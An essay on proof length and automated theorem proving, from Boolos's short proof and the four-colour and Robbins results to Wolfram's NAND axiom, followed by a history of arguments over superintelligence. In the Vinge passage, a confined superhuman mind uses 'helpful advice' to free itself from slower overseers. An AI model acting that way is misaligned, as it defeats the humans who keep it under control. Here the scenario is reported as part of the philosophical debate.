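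Nobody has to calculate f(5, 5), and the same page would work for f(1000, 1000). The proof can be this short because it uses N, the smallest set that contains 1 and is closed under "the number after". The definition of N refers to all sets at once, including the set of numbers with safe rows, which is itself defined in terms of N. In *A Lost Proof*, Benzmüller and Kerber explain why first-order definitions cannot replace it. One could try to define N through one particular set, but the proof needs sets that are defined through N, so the definitions would be circular.

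Most people already know something like N as the whole numbers. They see that D holds for 1 and passes from each number to the next, and that f(5, 5) is a whole number, and they accept the conclusion in seconds. Boolos concluded that no standard first-order system can be a good idealisation of how people recognise logical consequences, even first-order ones.

Ketland (2005) found the same pattern in ordinary life. If 100 people in a room each live in one of the 99 houses in a street, at least two share a house. Non-mathematicians told him that such inferences were obvious, but he estimated that a first-order derivation that mentioned no numbers or sets would probably run to more than 100 million symbols.

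### Who supplies the concept

In 2001 Benzmüller and Kerber thought that automatic provers were very far from finding Boolos's short proof. The definition of N was a "Eureka" step, and they thought that even a person who did not know the principle of induction had almost no chance of inventing it. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022), Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues gave provers the five premises and added two definitions: what an inductive set is, and what it means for f(x, y) to belong to the smallest one. The prover E found a short proof in 13.8 seconds, and two others took 85.7 and 231 seconds. E worked out the lemmas without help, including the step from one row to the next. When the researchers merged the two definitions into one, E needed 0.3 seconds.

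None of the provers could find a proof without the definitions. Their designers had followed the tradition of avoiding cuts, so the provers had no good way to propose new concepts. Benzmüller and colleagues thought a program could learn to propose such definitions whenever a problem contained a function like f, but left that to future work.

Machines now write proofs with many lemmas, though perhaps not very economically. Aryal compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library of machine-written proofs with mathlib. He estimated how much shorter each proof could be if it proved every repeated piece once and reused it, and what share of that saving the proof achieved. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the possible saving, and mathlib's achieved 73%. Among proofs that call no automated tools, the shares were 55% and 86%. Reviewers shorten mathlib's proofs before accepting them, which may explain part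 of the gap. The measure counts saved steps, so a proof that scores badly could still contain an important new idea.

Both sides of the larger dispute can use Boolos's example. Those who hold that all valid inference is one logic can argue that the long derivation and the short proof establish the same first-order consequence, and that N is teachable, since anyone who followed the proof above has used it. The other side can reply that a reasoner confined to first-order steps would never reach the conclusion at any speed. A machine that wrote 10¹⁰⁰ symbols a second would still need about f(4, 4) seconds, because dividing a tower of that size by 10¹⁰⁰ makes no noticeable difference. Faster hardware will never close this gap, but the difference is still one of practice, because unlimited time and paper would close it.

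So a mind with the right intermediate concept can prove in a page what it could not prove through speed alone. Gödel's speed-up theorem applies at every order, so there is always a higher-order system that shortens some proofs just as drastically. A machine might have concepts that relate to ours as N relates to counting one number at a time. The theorem does not establish whether people could learn them. People have been able to learn the systems Gödel compared, since someone who understands sets of numbers can go on to understand sets of sets.

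Speed helps once the language can express the concept. A fast machine could search through all second-order proofs of a few pages and eventually find Boolos's. The number of candidates is enormous, but it grows only exponentially with proof length and is far smaller than a tower of 65,536 twos.

### Checking an answer that one could not find

In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Buss reproduces in translation, Gödel asked how fast such a search could be. He imagined a machine that takes a formula and a number n and decides whether the formula has a proof of n symbols. The time needed to try every string grows exponentially with n. If the best machine needed only about n or n² steps, Gödel wrote, it could replace a mathematician's mental work on yes-or-no questions, apart from setting up the axioms. The mathematician would choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there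 would be no point in thinking further. Gödel considered it entirely possible that a machine could be that fast.

Computer scientists later put the question in general terms. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does 8,616,460,799 have a factor between 1 and 90,000?" is in NP, and its certificate is 89,681, the smaller factor of Jevons's number. For Gödel's question, the certificate is a proof of n symbols. His question is one of the hardest in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every other question in NP.

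Nobody knows whether P and NP are the same, though most computer scientists expect them to differ. Buss (1995), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, proved only that the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to n, as Gödel had claimed. In his 2021 talk, Buss argued against Gödel's optimism, reasoning that no fast method exists if mathematical discovery is inherently hard for people and machines, even working together, and if some of the hard cases involve proofs of moderate length. His first premise rests on experience, mostly with people. If P and NP differ, both people and machines would sometimes face problems whose answers they could check easily but had no fast general way of finding.

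A certificate has to be short enough for the checker to read. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, replaced the written proof with an exchange of questions and answers. The prover has unlimited computing power and may lie. The checker has only polynomial time, but can choose numbers at random.

A small example is counting how many of the four true-or-false assignments to x and y make "x or y" true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression x + y − xy equals 1 when "x or y" is true and 0 when it is false, so the count is the sum of this expression over the four cases. The prover claims that the sum is 3.

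1. The checker asks for the sum over y alone, with x left open. The prover sends x + 1. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 1 and 2, which add up to 3 as claimed.
2. The checker picks a random number for x, say 5. The claim is now that the expression with x = 5, summed over y, gives 6.
3. The prover sends the expression with x = 5, which is 5 − 4y. Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 are 5 and 1, which add up to 6.
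4. The checker picks a random number for y, say 7, and works out both 5 − 4 × 7 and 5 + 7 − 5 × 7. Both are −23, so the checker accepts.

A prover who claimed that the sum was 4 would have to begin with a false expression, such as 2x + 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and this one meets the correct line, x + 1, only at x = 0. If the checker picks 5, the prover must then defend the false claim that the remaining sum is 11, when it is 6. The checker catches the lie at the end by working out the original expression, unless one of the random numbers fell on a crossing point. If the checker chooses from a million numbers, the chance of this in any round is at most one in a million. Longer formulas give curves that can cross a few more times, so the checker chooses from a larger range. A formula with 100 variables has more than 10³⁰ cases, but the checker can verify the sum over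 all of them in 100 rounds.

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found this method for counting problems. Soon afterwards Adi Shamir extended it to every problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Both results date from 1990 and appeared in a journal in 1992. Since no problem outside PSPACE has such an interactive proof, computer scientists write the result as IP = PSPACE. The class includes the question of which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A written winning strategy would need a reply to every line of play and could be far too long to read. With Shamir's method, a player with unlimited computing power could convince a beginner who has a calculator and a pair of dice that the position is winning, though the check would take a long time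 for a large board.

The beginner would then know who wins but would have learned nothing about how to play. The beginner also could not easily convince anyone else, because the record of the exchange contains random numbers and answers that fit them, and a cheat who knew the numbers in advance could have made up such answers for a false claim. Only the person who chose the numbers, or someone who trusts that person, has good reason to believe the result.

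## 1976–2026: The first machine results that people could check but not explain

In June 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, mathematicians at the University of Illinois, announced a proof that nobody could read from beginning to end, because a computer had done much of it. The proof settled the four-colour problem, which Francis Guthrie had raised in 1852 while colouring a map of the English counties. Guthrie asked whether four colours are always enough to colour a flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours.

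### Four colours and 1,936 cases

The proof follows a plan by Alfred Kempe, who published a faulty version in 1879. Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with as few countries as possible. A formula by Leonhard Euler implies that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Kempe tried to show that no such country can occur in this smallest map.

- If the country has three neighbours or fewer, remove it. The remaining map is smaller, so four colours are enough for it. The neighbours use at most three of them, which leaves one for the missing country.
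- If it has four neighbours, they may use all four colours, say red, green, blue and yellow in order around it. Start at the red neighbour and follow only red and blue countries. If this chain never reaches the blue neighbour, swap red and blue along it, and red becomes free for the missing country. If the chain does reach the blue neighbour, it forms a wall between the green and yellow ones, so the same swap works with green and yellow.
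- If it has five neighbours, Kempe needed two swaps at once. Percy Heawood pointed out in 1890 that the first swap can spoil the second.

Appel and Haken used a list of 1,936 larger clusters of countries in place of the single country with five neighbours. They had to prove that every map contains at least one of these clusters, and that the smallest map needing five colours could not contain any of them.

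They did the first part by hand. They gave each country a score of 6 minus the number of its neighbours. In a map where three countries meet at every corner, these scores add up to 12. They then moved parts of the scores between neighbouring countries according to fixed rules. The total was still 12, so some country had to end with a positive score, and a long analysis showed that every such country lies in or next to a cluster from the list.

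A computer did the second part. For each cluster, it went through the colourings of the surrounding ring of countries and checked that every colouring that could arise either extended to the cluster or would do so after colour swaps like Kempe's. The largest rings had 14 countries. A ring of that size has 199,291 colourings, even when those that differ only in which colour is which are counted as one. The work took about 1,200 hours of computer time. Appel and Haken later wrote that their program had begun to surprise them by combining the tricks they had given it in cleverer ways than they would have tried.

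Mathematicians were divided over the proof. Defector's *What Gets Left Out Of Math's New Era* recalls that William Tutte, a leading expert on such problems, rejoiced that the pair had "smote the kraken", while others hated to see computers encroach on human ingenuity. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the theorem meant changing the meaning of "proof". Mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, that is, to read it through and see that it was right. Nobody could survey 1,200 hours of computing, so belief in the theorem rested partly on a computer experiment.

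Tymoczko imagined Martians with a mathematical genius called Simon. At first Simon proves his theorems in the ordinary way. Later he announces theorems without giving proofs, and the Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a reason. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people have better grounds for trusting their computers. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is only a way for people to assure themselves that they have one, and that the meaning of "proof" does not change if they can use a machine to do this.

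The later history mostly supports Teller. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt, a student, checked about 40 per cent of the part that Appel and Haken had done by hand and found an error, which they repaired. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to verify the whole proof, soon gave up, and made their own. Their version, published in 1997, has 633 clusters and 32 rules for passing scores, compared with 1,476 and 487 in the final version of Appel and Haken's. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a version in which the proof checker Coq confirmed every step, including the correctness of the programs that go through the cases. A sceptic now has to trust only Coq's small core and the statement of the theorem.

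None of this gave a reason why four colours are enough that doesn't pass through hundreds of cases. Mathematicians do have such a reason for other surfaces. Heawood found that a surface with g holes never needs more colours than

(7 + √(1 + 48g)) / 2, rounded down,

and Gerhard Ringel and Ted Youngs completed the proof in 1968 that some maps need that many. A ring-shaped surface like a doughnut's has one hole and needs seven. For g = 0 the formula gives 4, the right answer for flat maps, but Heawood's argument only works if there is at least one hole. So people can restate the theorem briefly and teach the strategy of the proof in an afternoon, while the cases themselves remain something they look up.

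### Perfect play without reasons

Two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. The game can be solved by working backwards. A player facing an empty pile has lost. A player facing one, two or three matches takes them all and wins. A player facing four must leave one, two or three, and loses. Piles of five, six and seven are wins, because the player can leave four, and a pile of eight is a loss. A computer could fill in a table of a million pile sizes this way. A person who looks at the first dozen entries notices that the losing piles are the multiples of four, and can then tell whether any pile is a win or a loss without the table.

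Chess programs build endgame tables by the same method. For a king and two bishops against a king and knight, there are about 121 million arrangements, after allowing for symmetry, with either side to move. The program marks every checkmate as lost for the side to move. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to one won for the opponent. For captures, it looks up the resulting position in smaller tables it has already made. It repeats this until it can mark no more positions, and the rest are draws. The table also records how many moves each win takes, so a player who consults it cannot go wrong. The table is therefore exact, unlike the judgements of neural networks such as AlphaZero, which later taught itself chess.

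Ken Thompson, who had helped create Unix at Bell Laboratories, made the table for two bishops against a knight in 1983. Chess players had thought this ending a draw since 1851, when Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a position in which the knight and its king seemed able to hold out near a corner. The table showed that the bishops win from almost everywhere, including that position, though it can take 66 moves to win the knight. The rules then gave a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, but for a few years the world chess federation raised the limit to 75 for this ending and a handful of others.

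Anyone can check a result in the table by following its lines of play or by writing another program. John Roycroft, an English endgame expert, tried to learn the ending from the table in a study with Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine intelligence. Roycroft worked through perfect games for months and improved a good deal, but did not master the ending. He found no rule like "multiples of four". In 1991 Lewis Stiller's program found a 243-move win with a rook and knight against two knights. The chess writer Tim Krabbé thought a grandmaster would understand these moves no better than someone who had learned the rules the day before.

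Perhaps such endings have no simple rule, or perhaps Roycroft needed a concept that nobody has thought of. The table contains only outcomes and distances, so it cannot show which is true. Michie thought that programs should have to do better, and in 1988 he proposed three criteria for machine learning. A program meets the weak criterion if it uses examples to improve its later performance. To meet the strong criterion, it must also state what it has learned in explicit symbols. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if, in addition, people who study this statement get better at the task.

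Stephen Muggleton, Ute Schmid and colleagues tested the ultra-strong criterion in 2018. Their program learned concepts that depend on relations between things and wrote them as short logical rules. "Grandparent" is a familiar example: X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of someone who is a parent of Y. Participants could not work out the concept being tested from examples alone, but they applied it correctly after reading the program's rule. So some concepts are hard for people to discover but easy to use, at least when the rule is only a line or two long. In 2021 some of the same researchers reported that people learning a simple two-player game could end up playing worse with an explanation than without one if the rule was too complicated to carry out in their heads.

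### The Robbins conjecture

The four-colour program and the endgame tables both worked through cases that people had laid out in advance. The program that proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996 had to find its own way from one equation to the next. The conjecture concerns Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In the notation of McCune, Veroff and colleagues (2002), in *Short Single Axioms for Boolean Algebra*, x + y means "x or y", and x′ means "not x". Herbert Robbins asked in the 1930s whether every law of this algebra follows from three equations:

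1. x + y = y + x
2. (x + y) + z = x + (y + z)
3. ((x + y)′ + (x′ + y)′)′ = y

The third equation holds in logic, as a quick check of both values of y shows. If y is true, both x + y and x′ + y are true, so both inner negations are false and the outer one is true. If y is false, the inner negations are x′ and x, one of which must be true, so the outer negation is false. Either way, the result is y. The conjecture is the converse, that any system obeying these three equations also obeys every other law of logic, such as x″ = x.

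Alfred Tarski, one of the leading logicians of the century, worked on the problem and gave it to his students, but none of them solved it. Steve Winker later proved that it would be enough to find two expressions c and d for which c + d = c. William McCune, at Argonne National Laboratory, wrote a program called EQP that derived new equations from old ones. In October 1996, after running for about eight days, it found such a pair, completing the proof.

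The central proof had fewer than twenty equations, so a patient reader could check it by hand. But the equations were long, and it was hard to see why each came next. People began rewriting them almost at once. Stanley Burris circulated what he called an anthropomorphized version, and Bernd Dahn published a reworked proof in the *Journal of Algebra* in 1998. Louis Kauffman invented a notation of nested boxes for negation to see the patterns the program had matched. A student can now learn from these versions how the proof works, but less about how anyone would have thought of it, because the expressions for c and d still look unmotivated until the last line.

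Mathematicians also began to use the result in other proofs. To show that another equation was enough for all of Boolean algebra, McCune and colleagues had a program derive Robbins's three equations from it and relied on the earlier result for the rest.

### One axiom for logic

The operation NAND, written p·q, can alone replace "and", "or" and "not". p·q is false if p and q are both true, and true otherwise, so p·p means "not p". In 1913 Henry Sheffer gave a set of axioms for logic that used only this operation, and the Irish logician Carew Meredith spent much of his life shortening such systems. By 1967 he had one with two axioms.

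Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the founder of a software company, looked for a single axiom by trying the possibilities in order of length. In 2018 Wolfram, in *Logic, Explainability and the Future of Understanding*, described the search. Nothing with up to five NANDs passed his tests. With six there were 288,684 candidates, of which 25 got further than the rest. He had a computer try to prove Sheffer's axioms from each of these, and two survived. The better known of them, which he found in January 2000, is

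((p·q)·r)·(p·((p·r)·p)) = r.

As with Robbins, one direction takes a minute to check. If r is false, both halves of the left side are true, so their NAND is false. If r is true, the first half is "p and q" and the second is "not p". These cannot both be true, so their NAND is true. The equation therefore holds in logic. The hard part is proving that it holds nowhere else, so that every other law of logic follows from it.

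A prover does this by fitting equations into one another. The clearest example comes from the proof that McCune and colleagues printed for the second surviving axiom. At one point their program had established the first line below, and it then derived the last:

1. (x·x)·(y·x) = x.
2. ((x·x)·(x·x))·(y·(x·x)) = x·x. (Line 1, with x·x in place of x.)
3. (x·x)·(x·x) = x. (Line 1, with x in place of y.)
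4. x·(y·(x·x)) = x·x. (Line 2, with its first part shortened by line 3.)

Each substitution is school algebra. The proof is hard for a human reader to follow because substitution is the only step allowed. Anyone who knows what NAND means would swap the two sides of a·b, but the prover may not do so until it has derived a·b = b·a from the axiom. Until then, it has proved almost nothing about the operation that a person would recognise.

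The proof from Wolfram's own axiom takes many more steps. He first printed it in 2002, on two pages of 4-point type. Wolfram Data Repository's *Proof of Wolfram's Axiom for Boolean Algebra* lists that version in 85 rows, each with its own list of substitutions. Wolfram's *Who Can Understand the Proof*, from January 2025, gives a newer version with 307 steps. The prover takes 104 steps to reach a·b = b·a, and by then a large share of the work is done. More than half of the lemmas leading to that result come from changing the variables in both equations until they fit, as in the example above. Without lemmas, the same derivation would need 83,314 applications of the axiom and pass through expressions tens of thousands of symbols long.

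A computer checks all this in moments. But Wolfram wrote that in a quarter of a century nobody, himself included, had "made much headway at all in understanding the proof". He would count it as understood if a person could follow and reproduce it, preferably with an "aha!" moment. He thought it would be pointless to learn the lemmas by rote, as medieval students learned the names of syllogisms, unless the pieces connected with ideas useful elsewhere.

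### Who found it, and whether it was the only surprise

Wolfram had sent his 25 candidates to McCune's group and asked whether their prover, Otter, could show that any was a single axiom. McCune and Robert Veroff reported in June 2000 that one was. The larger group's 2002 paper covers both axioms Wolfram names and proves that no single axiom written with NAND alone can be shorter. It left 16 other candidates of the same length undecided.

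Accounts of who deserves credit have changed. Matthew Szudzik once wrote that Veroff had proved the axiom and that Wolfram had been unable to, but in 2018 he retracted this in *Boolean Algebra/Simplicity* and pointed to Wolfram's own notes. Burris (2025) raised the subject with a group of mathematicians online in *A single axiom for Boolean algebra*. One of them, Bruno Le Floch, thought there was a good chance that Wolfram had found both axioms first, but added that McCune's group had published much earlier and described methods that others could repeat.

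Wolfram also claims that, to his knowledge, his axiom is the only truly unexpected result that automated theorem proving has ever found first. Provers had usually confirmed what people already believed, and the Robbins conjecture fits that description. But McCune and colleagues have a strong counterexample in the same paper. They looked for a single axiom that uses "or" and "not", by generating large numbers of equations, discarding those that also held in some system other than logic, and giving Otter up to ten seconds on each survivor. This produced

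(((x + y)′ + z)′ + (x + (z′ + (z + u)′)′)′)′ = z,

with a proof of 57 steps, and nine more axioms of the same length. Nobody had conjectured this equation. It has 22 symbols, whereas the shortest axiom previously known for "or" and "not" had 131. Wolfram's has 15, and the shortest known single axiom for NAND had 105. Mathematicians already knew in both cases that single axioms existed, so the surprise was of the same kind, namely that they could be so short.

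The claim is also out of date, if one counts programs other than traditional provers. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* lists announcements from the summer of 2026 that several old conjectures, including one that is 153 years old, are false.

### Attempts to explain the proof, and computational irreducibility

Wolfram tried several ways to make the proof easier to follow. He looked for recurring expressions to name, but naming them hardly compressed the proof. He then had the prover find proofs of 1,341 small theorems about NAND to see which lemmas were used most often. Forty-nine lemmas occurred in every proof. When he added these as axioms, the proof of a·b = b·a shrank to 51 lemmas but was no easier to understand. Apart from a·b = b·a itself, most of the important lemmas do not seem to appear in the mathematical literature.

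He also tried language models. When he asked for a proof, a typical model gave a plausible but worthless argument that relied on (a·b)·c being equal to a·(b·c), which is false for NAND. When he gave them the finished proof, the models wrote a decent introduction to the problem, but when he pressed them for details, they repeated what he had given them. These models date from early 2025 at the latest, and their successors are much better at mathematics, so we can infer little from the failure about what a model could do with the proof now. Norm Megill, who created a system for writing fully checkable proofs, was working on a simpler version of the proof shortly before he died in December 2021, according to Wolfram's *Notes & Thanks*.

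Wolfram suspects that no explanation exists, because of what he calls computational irreducibility. In the game with matches, "multiples of four" is a shortcut that gives the answer for a pile of a million without working through the smaller piles. A process is computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so the only way to learn what it will do is to run it. His standard examples are cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which a simple rule sets each cell's next colour from the colours around it. He shows some patterns that last exactly 100 steps and then die out. In most cases, he writes, all one can say is that they "live 100 steps because they do". He thinks there is probably no further reason why his theorem is true either.

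This is a guess about one theorem, and Wolfram presents it as one. Irreducibility rules out a general method for shortening every computation, but a particular proof may still have a short form. Yampolskiy's argument from compression leaves the same possibility open. Wolfram expects every irreducible process to have some features that can be predicted more quickly, though these may not be the ones people care about. He also mentions the history of cubic equations, where mathematicians found real-number solutions only by using imaginary numbers that cancel at the end. An idea from outside the system might similarly help with his axiom.

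Work by McCune and colleagues gives some reason to think that Wolfram's proof could at least be shorter. Instead of accepting the first proofs that Otter found, they repeatedly blocked some of the equations in a proof and had the program search for a route around them. In their final proof for the second axiom, a·b = b·a is the twentieth new equation. The comparison with Wolfram's 104 steps is inexact because the axioms differ and the two programs count steps differently, and nobody claims to find those twenty equations illuminating either. But it suggests that some of the length of Wolfram's proof comes from how the prover searches. It also matters how hard people have tried. The Robbins conjecture was famous, and readable versions of its proof appeared within two years, whereas only a handful of people seem to have worked seriously on Wolfram's proof.

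Even if Wolfram is right, his view gives little support to the idea that a machine could understand what people cannot. An irreducible process has no shortcut for people or machines. The program that found the 307 steps kept up to about a million candidate lemmas in memory while it searched, and it too had to go through them to find out which ones helped the proof.

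## 1965–2026: The argument over minds greater than ours

An endgame table or a theorem prover outdoes people at only one task. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codes, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought someone would probably build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000, and that human survival depended on building it early.

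Good's definition covers only performance, so it would include both a machine that thought exactly as people do, but a million times faster, and a machine whose ideas no person could ever grasp. Most of the later argument is about whether the second kind of machine is possible.

### Shared limits and human limits

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that people and aliens could converse because they would think in similar ways. He called his arguments "very weak". One was that every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials, so it has to keep track of objects, causes and goals, and remember the methods that worked.

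Minsky's other argument is that good simple ideas are sparse. He reported running large numbers of the simplest possible Turing machines. Most stopped at once or looped, and most of those that did anything more interesting did a form of counting. A mind that tries simple ideas first will therefore come across arithmetic and find no close substitute. If aliens agreed with us about every sum except 7 + 5, which they took to be 13, they would contradict themselves. They would accept that 7 + 4 is 11, so adding 1 to 11 would have to give 13, but they would also accept that 11 + 1 is 12. To keep 7 + 5 = 13, they would have to change most other sums.

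This argument works best when the ideas are simple and the limits are tight. A person cannot remember 121 million chess positions and so needs concepts, but Ken Thompson's endgame program could store the whole table and do without them. A machine with much more memory than a person has less need to arrive at the same ideas.

Stephen Wolfram also thinks that all intelligence is alike at an abstract level, but he expects much less communication between its different forms. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, he argues that many natural systems perform computations as sophisticated as those in human brains. He concludes that alien intelligence is all around us but differs from ours in its details, so two systems can have equal computing power and still be unable to communicate.

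The linguist Noam Chomsky argues from biology that human minds have limits. He separates problems, which people can hope to solve, from mysteries, which lie beyond human abilities. The inborn equipment that lets a child pick up a language from scattered examples also makes other things hard or impossible to learn, and he expects the same of whatever equipment lets people do science. Similarly, a rat can master a complicated maze, but not one that requires it to turn at every prime-numbered junction.

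In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property. He argued that people are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness, as monkeys are to the property of being an electron. Introspection doesn't reveal brain tissue and studying the brain doesn't reveal experience, so neither leads to the concept that would connect them. He thought the property was perfectly natural and that a different sort of mind might grasp it.

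Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, objected that monkeys are not puzzled by electrons because they cannot even ask about them, whereas people understand the question about consciousness very well. People do differ from monkeys in this way, but being able to ask a question does not guarantee being able to understand the answer. Four-year-olds, for example, often ask questions whose answers they cannot yet follow.

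### A dog with a thousand years to think

If minds have limits of this kind, speed may not overcome them. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge raised the point in an essay on what he called the Singularity, the moment when machines surpass people and human forecasts stop working. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. Vinge (1993) asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. After some years of their own time, the prisoners would surely think of "helpful advice" that also happened to set them free.

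Vinge called a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman". "Strong superhumanity" would take more than speed, and he found it hard to describe. To illustrate it, he asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach a single human insight after a thousand years of dog life. At a million times normal speed, those years would pass in less than nine hours. He added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

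Few people would expect much from speeding up the dog, because its limits don't come from a lack of time. The example leaves open whether any possible mind could exceed ours as ours exceeds a dog's, but it means that a sped-up human mind and a better mind could be different things. In 1997 a group of Vinge's readers tried to work out whether they are.

### Twenty poodles

On 5 October 1997 Nick Bostrom, then a graduate student working on a paper about superintelligence, wrote to the Extropians, a mailing list for discussing future technology. His *How Long Before Superintelligence?* came out the following year and argued that superintelligence would arrive in the first third of the 21st century.

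Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, asked whether a human brain would be a superintelligence if it ran fast enough, and whether a dog's would. He started from Turing's idea that any person of normal intelligence, given scrap paper, time and patience, can do the work of a universal machine. Assuming that Penrose is wrong about minds, a universal machine can compute whatever a finite superintelligence does. So a person who ran the right program fast enough could be a superintelligence. Bostrom guessed that the program might be short enough to memorise, perhaps a few facts about the layout of a neural network and a simple learning rule.

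He then gave a recipe for doing the same with dogs:

1. Teach twenty poodles the basic operations of a Turing machine. Coloured lights give the input, and the dog answers by pushing with a paw. Bostrom allowed a few months for this.
2. Copy the dogs' brains into a very large computer, where they run back and forth along a simulated tape. The instructions are on the tape, so the dogs need not remember them.
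3. Bored dogs make mistakes, but not all at the same moment. Take the majority's answer each time, and give any dog that disagrees a simulated electric shock.
4. Have the dogs run the intelligent program.

Hal Finney (1997), a programmer, replied that Bostrom had assumed the hard part, since anyone with a superintelligent program could run it on a computer instead of using dogs. He thought the interesting question was how difficult the program would be to create. He also pointed out that fast humans or dogs could create a superintelligence by running the program without being one themselves, because the intelligence would belong to a new entity. In a similar argument on the list in 1996, Finney had maintained that an average person would never arrive at general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long they thought. He suggested testing this by giving an average person hard Mensa puzzles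 and unlimited time, though he admitted that cheating might be difficult to prevent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997), then 18 and later known for his warnings about AI, made the second objection more bluntly that evening: "It isn't the human that's superintelligent, it's the program." He argued that it makes no difference whether a human, a dog, a robot or a computer carries out the operations, and said Bostrom was wrong for much the same reason as the philosopher John Searle.

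Anders Sandberg (1997), a neuroscientist, agreed the next morning and distinguished qualitative intelligence, the ability to find good solutions, from quantitative intelligence, the ability to solve many problems in a given time. Speed increases only quantitative intelligence. An uploaded dog would remain a dog even if it lived for millennia. The poodles in Bostrom's scheme would be no more intelligent than single neurons in a brain.

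Bostrom agreed that afternoon that only the whole system would be superintelligent, and he called his own message "rather silly". He then offered a better claim, which he labelled (H). He claimed that, in less than a week, one could teach a person of normal intelligence who knows the basics of a programming language to program an arbitrarily powerful computer so that it achieves superintelligence. The computer would have cameras, microphones and robot arms. Bostrom thought a suitable program might fit on the back of an envelope, and a clever person might discover it in a few months or even an afternoon. He supposed nobody had bothered to find it because it would be far too slow for any real computer.

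(H) is about what people can create, not what they can carry out. List members soon found a difficulty with it too. Damien Sullivan suggested that evolution already supplies a simple method: try many things, keep whatever works best and repeat. Bostrom replied on 7 October that this search needs a formal test of intelligence, because a person could not judge every candidate by hand. An ordinary IQ test would not work, because the search would produce a network that could answer only those questions.

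The discussion then turned to infinitely fast computers. Bostrom suspected they were logically impossible because they could solve problems that Turing had proved unsolvable. Finney recalled Drexler's rumoured plan to simulate all of evolution, and joked that the simulated creatures would stop improving once they reached human level and would run their own simulation to do the rest.

### Why running a program is not understanding it

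Searle had published his argument in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People pass questions in Chinese under the door, and the man follows the rules to write replies that a Chinese speaker finds sensible. Because the man understands neither the questions nor the replies, Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding. Many of his opponents reply that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system may understand Chinese.

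Searle argued that because the man inside the system does not understand, the whole system does not either. Bostrom had inferred that the person inside is intelligent from the intelligence of the whole. Yudkowsky replies to both that the person inside and the program can differ in what they understand.

This is the central objection to arguments from universality, because the simplest of them has the same form as Bostrom's first message:

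1. A machine's thoughts are computations.
2. A person with enough paper and time can carry out any computation.
3. So a person can carry out the computation behind any thought the machine has.
4. So a person can think any thought the machine can think.

Turing's analysis of the clerk supports the second line, and the third follows. The fourth does not follow, because carrying out a computation does not necessarily give someone the thoughts that the computation produces. If it did, the poodles would understand quantum theory whenever they simulated a physicist. A clerk working through a machine's program is thinking about which square to read next.

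Universality therefore establishes little about understanding. A stronger conclusion would require showing that human minds can take in any idea as their own, which depends on the program a human brain already runs and not just on the universality of its hardware.

### Deutsch on people as explainers

David Deutsch makes this further claim. He told Patel that his argument has two halves, one about hardware and one about software. The software half appears in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he describes people as universal explainers, able to explain anything that anyone can explain. He argues that some abilities arrive in a single jump and have no higher level. He says he tentatively guesses that explanation is one of them, and that any true artificial intelligence would be a person in this sense.

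In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch expands on his reasoning, starting from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that all new knowledge comes from guessing at explanations and then criticising the guesses. Even imitation depends on this, because someone who watches a neighbour cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling has to guess what it is for before copying it usefully. If every thinker has to create explanations this way, there can be no higher kind of thinking. Deutsch therefore rejects the fear that people will be like insects beside an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities). He argues that the two would differ only in speed and memory, and that technology can equalise both.

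So Deutsch could accept everything Yudkowsky wrote in 1997. The poodles understand nothing because the clever program is not their own, whereas people already run a universal one. He told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone could change its neurons intricately enough. The ape has less memory, but people don't use all of theirs at once.

This lets Deutsch also answer Rees's chimpanzee example by saying that chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory because they cannot create explanations at all, whereas people can. But nobody would say, after such an operation, that chimpanzees had been able to understand quantum theory all along. If people needed a similar change to follow a machine, Rees would be right about people as they are now. Deutsch therefore has to hold that people will need only more speed, more memory and ordinary learning.

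His one general argument for this in the book is that believing in a part of the world that only superhuman minds could explain is like believing in the supernatural. Rees can reject the comparison, because the beings Rees imagines would explain their discoveries by ordinary science. Chimpanzees cannot learn quantum theory, but that does not make it supernatural.

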